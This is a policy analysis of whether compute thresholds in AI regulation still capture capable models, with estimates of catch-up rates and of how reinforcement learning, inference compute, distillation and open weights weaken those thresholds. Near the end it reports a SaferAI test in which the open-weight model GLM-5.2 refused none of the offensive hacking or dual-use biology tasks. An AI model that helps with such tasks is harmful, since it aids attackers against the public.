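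The choice of capability measure explains a good part of the pattern. Estimates based on loss are 2 or 3, while those based on test scores are mostly 6 or more. Post-training can raise test scores greatly without improving text prediction, so loss misses a kind of progress that affects how dangerous a model is. Test scores, however, overstate the capability of newer models when developers prepare them for particular tests or when test questions leak into the training data. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing tests on which leading laboratories publish results with tests on which they do not. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to about a doubling of compute on their scale, but the difference could be due to chance. Preparation for tests may inflate the estimates somewhat, but on this evidence it does not explain the gap between 3 and 16.

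The choice of starting model also matters. If its developer was wasteful, part of the measured fall may only reflect later developers avoiding that waste. This distortion is largest soon after the first model appears and shrinks over the years, which is one reason to distrust trend lines that cover only a few months. Even this kind of fall affects a threshold in practice, though, because a later model does reach the same capability with less compute or a smaller size.

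The estimates also differ in which models they track. Scher and the direct method track the models that set a new record for the least training compute at each capability level, which suits a regulator who wants to know when a compute threshold could first miss a model at that level. The main estimate in the Rosetta Stone paper tracks the most capable models of each period, whose developers had less reason to economise on compute. Neither approach measures the typical developer, who usually reaches a given level later and with more compute than the record-holder.

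Including distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, makes only a modest difference to the estimated rate in these data. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because the compute of the final training run omits what went into the stronger model. Adding them back lowered the rate from about 6 to about 5. Laboratories often do not disclose whether they used distillation, so the set meant to exclude distilled models may still contain some. Scher includes distilled models because developers will go on using existing models to train new ones. That is the right choice for setting a threshold, because the laws count the compute of the model being assessed.

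The estimates are also not fully independent. Ho co-wrote the sources for four of the seven rows, and Scher relies on Epoch AI's compute figures. Many of those figures are guesses by outsiders, because leading laboratories rarely publish their training compute, and an error in them would affect several rows.

About 10 a year seems the most defensible single figure at present for the catch-up rate of finished models. It is both the median of the direct method and Ho's best guess, and it is not far from Scher's median of 16. A rate of 3 leaves out most of the gains from post-training, while 60 depends on a few very steep lines. At a rate of 10, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in two years, and the tenfold safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggested would last one year. But the evidence doesn't rule out a rate of 3 or 30, so a regulator who plans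 around 10 should be prepared for either.

### Why parameter count dropped out

Model size once seemed a natural proxy for capability. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was much larger and more capable than its predecessors, and people got used to ranking models by size. Executive Order 14110 still required a covered model to have at least tens of billions of parameters.

The link weakened because developers learned to use more data. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a budget of 10^23 operations can train a model of 100 billion parameters on 170 billion tokens, or one of a billion parameters on 17 trillion. The Chinchilla correction led developers to train smaller models on more text. Many have since used far more text per parameter than it recommends, because larger models cost more to run and a company that expects heavy use saves money by training a small model for longer.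 In Ho's comparison, gpt-oss-20b has about an eighth of GPT-3's parameters and took about the same compute to train, but performs far better.

Mixture-of-experts models then made parameter counts ambiguous. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only around 3 billion of them to process each token, so its memory needs depend on the first number and its computing needs on the second. Legislators who set a limit in parameters have to specify whether it applies to total or active parameters.

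The "densing law", which Chaojun Xiao, Jie Cai and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, is an estimate of how fast the necessary model size falls. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a reference series would need to perform equally well, so a model with 4 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. They found that the best density among open models doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, the number of parameters needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

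That looks very close to a catch-up rate of 10, but part of the resemblance is accidental. Developers often make up for a smaller model by training it on more text, and then compute falls by less than the parameter count. The law also describes the best models on public tests, so it shares the weaknesses of Scher's estimate. Extreme cases are also hard to interpret. In Scher's data, EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a Korean model with 1.2 billion parameters, reached the same 25-point level as Llama 3.1-405B about a year later, with less than a three-hundredth of the parameters. The critic who raised this example could not explain it.

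Legislators have mostly stopped using model size to decide which models to regulate. The definitions of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois do not mention it. In the EU AI Act, a recital still treats a billion parameters as one sign that a model is general-purpose, and an annex lists parameter count among the factors the Commission should consider when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. To judge whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission's guidelines now use training compute instead. Size still matters to regulators in one respect, because it largely determines what hardware can run a model.

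### Test scores and dangerous capability

None of these estimates is based on a direct measure of dangerous capability. Of the 38 tests behind the common capability scale, one, Cybench, consists of hacking exercises, and none measures help with biological or chemical weapons. Most of the others test mathematics, coding, general knowledge or reasoning.

Models that do well on some tests tend to do well on most, which is some reason to use general capability as a stand-in, but the exceptions are large enough to matter for a threshold. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 points, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues likewise found that Anthropic's models did better on a programming test than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test of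 identifying where a photograph was taken. Developers choose which skills to prioritize, and a catch-up rate averaged over many tests partly reflects those choices.

This matters more if Millidge is right that most of the progress comes from data. Training on programming text and exercises would probably help a model with hacking, which draws on many of the same skills, but might not help it much with the practical problems of growing a pathogen. A developer could also remove dangerous biology from its training data. Its next model might then need more compute than the last to reach the same dangerous capability, even though it needed less for everything else.

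Ho and colleagues note that anyone can fit their scale to a chosen set of tests if enough models have taken overlapping ones. To measure the rate for hacking or biology, researchers would need to give the same dangerous-capability tests to models from several years, including small and old ones that nobody now considers a threat, and know how much compute each took to train. Until someone does this, a regulator who applies a rate of 10 to biological weapons is relying on a figure that comes mostly from tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

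## How far do reinforcement learning and inference compute weaken the link?

Much of the improvement in test scores comes from compute used after pre-training. Developers use some of it for reinforcement learning, which the American state laws include in their count. The rest is inference compute, which users need to run the finished model and which no law counts. Because of reinforcement learning, some counted operations add far more capability than others. The same model can also perform at very different levels depending on how much inference compute the user gives it.

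### How a model gains ability after pre-training

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or software that must pass tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on two of its language models, describes a typical method. At each step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks. A checker gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the training program subtracts the average reward for that task's 16 attempts. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of passing attempts more likely and those of failing attempts less likely. It drops any task on which all 16 attempts pass or all fail, because there is no difference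 in reward to learn from.

Over many training steps, the model learns habits that lead to correct answers, such as splitting a problem into parts or testing a program before submitting it. These habits use more tokens, and in Xiaomi's runs, test scores and tokens per task generally rose together.

Once a model has such habits, a user can get more out of it by letting it reason for longer, so that it has room to find and fix its own mistakes. Repeated sampling is an alternative that needs no long chain of reasoning. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

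1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, but the user still has to recognise the correct answer. A user who cannot check the answers can take the most common one, but that fails whenever the model usually makes the same mistake. Agent software combines both methods by letting a model run programs, search the web and divide work among several copies of itself.

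*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) mathematically derives a pattern often seen in experiments, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found roughly this pattern in hacking tests, where each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

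### Why a plain sum of operations becomes a worse guide

Pre-training made up an estimated 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote in 2025 with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Its main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was probably built on the older GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, o1 scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 48. On the hardest problems of a mathematics test, o1 scored 95 percent and GPT-4o scored 50. Yet the reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI argues that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

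Part of that gain came from o1's much longer answers rather than its training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford separates the two effects for two Anthropic models, Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At equal answer length, the reasoning training improved performance modestly. Most of the improvement came from answers about 30 times as long, which the older model could not have used productively. The distinction hardly matters for a compute threshold, because both gains become available through a training stage that adds very little to the measured training compute.

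Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At tenfold every four months, a stage that uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training catches up with it in eight months. Growth that fast has to slow once the stage is expensive, and developers now seem to differ widely in how much compute they use for it. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had already used as much compute as pre-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts reinforcement learning at 17 percent of total compute for one fully documented set of models. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by a marketing firm, says that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning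 on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent of the compute budget at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million.

A plain sum of pre-training and reinforcement learning compute accounts poorly for this variety. Ord estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it use three times as many tokens, or roughly doubling its pre-training compute. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 10 percent, the sum rises by 9 percent, far less than the gain in capability would suggest. If the two amounts start out equal, the same tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the sum 5.5-fold for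 the same gain. A threshold on the sum would tend to miss models of the first kind and could capture too many models whose developers used a lot of compute on reinforcement learning for little improvement.

The exact exchange rate is doubtful. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read the slopes off an OpenAI chart with few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that, in small experiments, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of an older one. A more accurate exchange rate would change the size of the error, but an early tenfold increase and a late one would still count as very different amounts of progress in the sum.

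The stages also differ in how efficiently they use chips. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, where much of their time goes to generating the model's attempts at tasks. An auditor who estimates operations from chip-hours therefore has to know how the developer divided those hours between the stages.

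### Later models that did more with less

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Before GPT-5, each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the previous one, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

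Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new reasoning techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new kind of post-training produces about the same result as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older kind. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competitors were gaining on it, and it didn't have time to run the additional experiments and prepare the additional training tasks this would have required.

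A compute threshold set between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. But the compute figures are outside estimates and cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that reinforcement learning would soon take up so much of the compute budget that expanding it further would require a larger total budget.

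Xiaomi's 2026 report allows a comparison using published numbers. The pre-training compute below is estimated with the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, and excludes a later stage of training on agent tasks. DeepSWE tests models on long programming jobs.

| | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 15 billion | 42 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 48 trillion | 30 trillion |
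| Estimated pre-training compute | 4.3 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Cost of reinforcement learning | $0.9 million | $2.6 million |
| DeepSWE score before it | 48.7 | 58.4 |
| DeepSWE score after it | 65.7 | 72.6 |

After reinforcement learning, Flash scores seven points higher than Pro did before its own reinforcement learning, with a little over half of Pro's pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning adds very little to the compute count. A step processes at most 3.7 billion tokens, so updating Flash's parameters takes about 3.3 × 10^20 operations per step, or 10^22 over the 30 steps in Xiaomi's timeline. That is about 0.2 percent of pre-training compute. Writing and grading the attempts and handling very long texts add to this total, but even a total ten times as large would be only about 2 percent.

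Programming made up 68 percent of the training tasks, so DeepSWE tests what the models had practised most. Cybersecurity made up only 4 percent, but scores on Xiaomi's own hacking test rose too. When both models get reinforcement learning, Pro is still seven points ahead. Training compute therefore ranks these two correctly when they have gone through the same stages of training, but incorrectly when one has had a stage that the other has not.

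The catch-up rates based on test scores already include most of these gains, so a regulator who adds a separate allowance for reinforcement learning would count them twice. The rates only partly include gains from inference compute, because each score depends on how much of that compute the tester allowed.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

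effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs about as well as one trained with 10^26.8 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training compute is still below both the European and the American thresholds, but it performs like a model above both. Someone who cares about only a few tasks can afford to multiply inference by a very large factor for those tasks.

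Making up for less training with more inference can greatly increase the computation each task takes. For example, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations to train, and a model with a tenth of each takes a hundredth as many. If the large model needs a million tokens for a demanding task, it uses 2 × 10^18 operations. In the later paper, Ord cites estimates that 1,000 times the inference makes up for 100 times less training, so if both developers use equally good methods, the small model needs a billion tokens. Each token takes a tenth as many operations as in the large model, so the task takes 2 × 10^20 operations, a hundred times what the large model uses.

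At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, this costs about $140 per task, compared with $1.40 for the large model. The table covers the range of exchange rates in the earlier research.

| Value of ten times the inference, in pre-training compute | Extra inference needed | Computing cost per task | Tasks before the small model has used more compute in total |
|---|---|---|---|
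| 10 times | 100 times | $14 | 5.5 million |
| 4.6 times | 1,000 times | $140 | 500,000 |
| 3.2 times | 10,000 times | $1,400 | 50,000 |

In the middle row, training the small model costs $0.7 million and running it on 10,000 tasks costs $1.4 million, while just training the large model costs $70 million. Running the small model on 100 million tasks would cost $14 billion, so a company serving that many would much prefer the large one. The trade therefore suits a user with a few valuable targets far better than a business with a mass market.

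These prices are probably too low, because chips usually run less efficiently when running a model than when training one. The example also assumes that the user can make use of a billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a single chain of reasoning that long would take nearly four months, so the user would have to divide most of the work among parallel attempts. The example's most important assumption is that the exchange rate holds over a thousandfold increase.

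### Where more inference stops helping

Ord doubts that last assumption. Many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of extra inference overcomes, and someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. With repeated sampling, for example, a task the model completes once in a million attempts takes on the order of a million attempts, and extra attempts don't help if the model never succeeds. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning has made tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference. But Ord also expected laboratories to find methods that plateau later, and pointed out that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

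Researchers at AISI have since measured where the plateaus are. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models from 2025 and 2026 on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. They counted a result as a plateau if a tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the range would add less than one percentage point to the score.

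The benefit of using more inference compute depended heavily on the task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On the very difficult mathematics problems of FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though this figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. On AISI's set of short hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

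Newer models generally made better use of large inference budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off first, while most later ones kept improving. The gain from inference compute thus depends on how the developer trained the model, especially on training that adds little to the operation count. If an old and a new model have the same operation count, below a regulatory threshold, the new one may gain more capability from extra inference compute.

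The researchers credited a model if any of its many submissions was correct, and in half of the runs on the main benchmarks they told it whether each submission was right. Both choices inflate the results, and a user who cannot check answers would gain less.

AISI's longer hacking tests help show how much inference compute can make up for a weaker model. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. But at a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o (released in 2024) to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). Even a 59 percent improvement would have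 raised GPT-4o's average to fewer than three steps.

A larger token budget greatly improves the performance of the best models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

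AISI finds the largest gains from inference compute where an agent can check its own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics, and suggests that gains may be smaller where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. An attacker learns at once whether an exploit works, but someone trying to grow a pathogen has to wait for an experiment, which a model cannot replace by thinking for longer. If this holds, inference compute weakens a training compute threshold much more as a guard against hacking than against biological weapons.

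### How the rules treat inference

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none of them addresses inference. The state definitions of a frontier model don't address it either.

Whether a rule counts an operation can therefore depend on when it happens. Under the state laws, the operations a model uses to write out a solution to a mathematics problem are part of its training compute if it does so during reinforcement learning, but not if it writes out the same solution for a customer. Other cases are less clear. Epoch AI notes that the EU Act includes the compute for generating synthetic training data, while the American order left it out. It also notes that existing rules do not address the compute that goes into reward models, which score a model's attempts. Grading accounted for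 12.7 percent of what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for Pro.

Ansari cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold. Three involve fine-tuning, reusing or enlarging existing models. The fourth, heavy use of inference, is the only one that needs no additional training. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design and 10^24 in another that relies on inference. Like Heim and Koessler, Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful as a first filter.

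According to Ord, a threshold that included inference compute would have to identify dangerous uses, rather than dangerous objects as current thresholds are meant to do. A developer knows a model's training compute before release but cannot know how much inference compute a customer will later use on one task. Ord suggests a lower training compute threshold for models that have learned to use a lot of inference compute, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

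### What heavy inference costs

The need for money and chips limits how far a capability can spread this way. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used. Ord points out that if a capability needs 100 times as much inference, a company with a given stock of chips can perform only 1 percent as many tasks at once. In the worked example, chips that could handle a million tasks at once with the large model could handle 10,000 with the small one. A stolen or freely downloadable model is also less useful to people who cannot afford the inference it needs to reach its full capability.

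That protects better against widespread misuse than against a few determined attackers. A criminal group or a government may need to succeed only a handful of times, and $140 or even $1,400 per attempt would not deter it. Ord notes that inference is also harder to observe than training because users can spread it over many data centres.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability also falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. At the estimated yearly rate, the $140 task would cost $14 to $28 a year later.

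Much of that fall, however, comes from switching to newer and better models, and a regulator can count the training compute of each one. A model already below the threshold gets cheaper to run only when chips or software improve, and both are improving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

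## What do distillation and open weights do to a threshold?

A developer can also save compute by building on a model that someone else has already trained. In distillation, the developer collects the outputs of a strong model, called the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. If the strong model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the developer can start from the finished model instead. Either way, most of the computation behind the new model's abilities was done earlier, often by another company. Whether that computation counts towards a compute threshold depends on how the law defines the total.

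### How distillation works

The simplest method uses only text. The developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student on them as ordinary text. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused.

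A developer who has the teacher's weights can also use its probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token v a probability. If the teacher's probability is p_T(v) and the student's is p_S(v), training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been nearly as good, so the student learns more from each position. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly return only text, so developers use this method mainly with their own models or with open-weight ones.

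Training the student model takes little compute because the teacher model has already found the solutions. A small model fails at hard tasks nearly every time, so it learns little from reinforcement learning, but it can learn from a teacher's worked answers straight away.

Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models shows how much computing distillation can save. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and brought a student with 8 billion parameters to 67.6 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Distillation brought the same student to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU-hours. In this form of distillation, the student wrote the answers and a larger Qwen model supplied the target probabilities for each token.

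### Counting a student's training compute

Take a student with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, of which 100 billion come from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters. By the usual rules of thumb for training and running a model:

training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

writing the teacher's answers: 2 × 10^11 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is less than 2 percent of the American threshold of 10^26 and about 18 percent of the European threshold of 10^25. Generating the teacher's answers accounts for only about 1 percent of it. If the developer had kept only one answer in 16, generating all the answers, including the discarded ones, would have taken 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Even if the teacher had generated all 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 3.8 × 10^24, still below both thresholds.

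The student would cross the American threshold only if the teacher's own training took about 10^26 operations and the law counted those too. There is a reasonable case for counting them, since the student would lack some of its abilities without that training. But the rule would cover many models that it shouldn't, because it would assign the teacher's full compute to every student, including a tiny model that had learned only to summarise emails. The web also contains so much AI-written text that many developers train on some teacher's outputs without knowing it. A law could instead assign each student a share of the teacher's compute, but it is hard to see how legislators would choose the share.

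### How the rules treat distilled and modified models

The EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation, so the 2 × 10^22 operations that produced the teacher's answers count towards the student's total. The teacher's training probably doesn't count, because the Act covers activities meant to improve the model itself, and the teacher's developer may not know the student exists.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a separate test for modified models. A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot know the original's training compute and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations instead.

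Distillation into an existing model can use far less compute than this threshold. If the Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training on them once took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. Alibaba had trained the original model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 7.8 × 10^24 operations. The modification therefore used about three millionths of the original compute, roughly a hundred thousand times less than the guidelines require before a modifier counts as a new provider.

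California's SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's original training run and in later modifications. The total for a student model that starts as a downloaded model therefore includes the downloaded model's training compute, but the total for a student trained from scratch on that model's answers does not. The act places its duties on developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a company that downloads a frontier model and modifies it with little compute is not a frontier developer, even though the modified model is a frontier model.

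California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with modification more directly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a distinct covered model, while one fine-tuned with less would have counted as a derivative.

New York went furthest in regulating distilled models. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the student model's compute cost more than $5 million. The Center for Data Innovation notes that amendments in March 2026 replaced this clause with California's language. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the clause in effect set a second threshold for distilled models at about one-fourteenth of the main one. It would still not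 have covered the student model in the example above, whose compute costs about $1.3 million.

To enforce such a clause, a state would also have to find out where a student model's training data came from. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers to report their own compute. None of them can independently verify by technical means whether a developer has used distillation to get around a threshold.

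### What students learn

The best-known results come from DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, an open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek also released six student models, which are existing Alibaba and Meta models it trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by a version of R1. The table gives percentage scores for R1, three of the students and a comparison model trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation. MATH-500 is a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

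| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The largest student in the table came within ten points of R1 on every test and scored far higher on AIME than the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, fine-tuning the student took about 3 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.1 percent of what Alibaba had used to train the base model.

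The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH-500, but on the science questions of GPQA Diamond it scored only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A likely reason is that a small model can learn a method for solving equations but has little room to store scientific facts.

Comparisons this clean are rare for newer models because developers seldom disclose that they learned from a competitor's model, so the evidence from 2026 is indirect. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, and it scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations and scores 150. The margins of error for the two scores overlap.

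At a catch-up rate of 10, the compute needed would have fallen about threefold between the two releases, but the estimated difference is elevenfold. Distillation could explain some of the rest, as could errors in the estimates. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

Test scores may also make followers look closer to the leading models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled products could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios was making an accusation, but his wording also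 implies that such products are weaker in other respects.

### Whether dangerous capabilities transfer

Distillation preserves selected skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, according to the Reuters investigation. This matters much more to a company that wants to sell a general assistant than to someone who wants a model for one harmful purpose. A second Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, republished by MyJoyOnline, found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train smaller, specialised systems.

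Closed models refuse many requests for help with attacks, so their outputs contain few direct demonstrations. This may not matter much for hacking, since a student model can learn many of the same skills from harmless programming work. Building biological weapons depends more on detailed knowledge. The R1 results suggest that small students absorb such knowledge poorly, and a closed teacher model may also withhold it. This difference between hacking and biological weapons is inferred from mathematics and science tests. Researchers could test it directly by training otherwise identical students with and without a teacher's outputs, then measuring their dangerous capabilities.

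The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns that distilled models may lack the guardrails of the originals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The test compared finished models, so it cannot show how much distillation contributed to GLM-5.2's results, but it suggests that the capability gap in biology is also short.

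In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open models did relatively worse on long attacks than on short exercises. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it, on short hacking tasks. But on AISI's 32-step attack simulation, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that came out seven months before it. This is consistent with trailing developers copying individual skills more easily than the ability to sustain a long plan. However, AISI used only a few long simulations and could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

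### How long open-weight models take to catch up

An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates it from a general index that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open model was available by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

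Earlier open-weight models also lagged. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The lag is longer on hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete.

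| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Leading models | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
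| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different dates and compare different models. GLM-5.3 had been out for about a month when Epoch AI measured its lag, whereas AISI counts from release to release. Raschka compares open models only with publicly available ones and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model of the spring, only to selected organisations, so a comparison with public models would leave it out.

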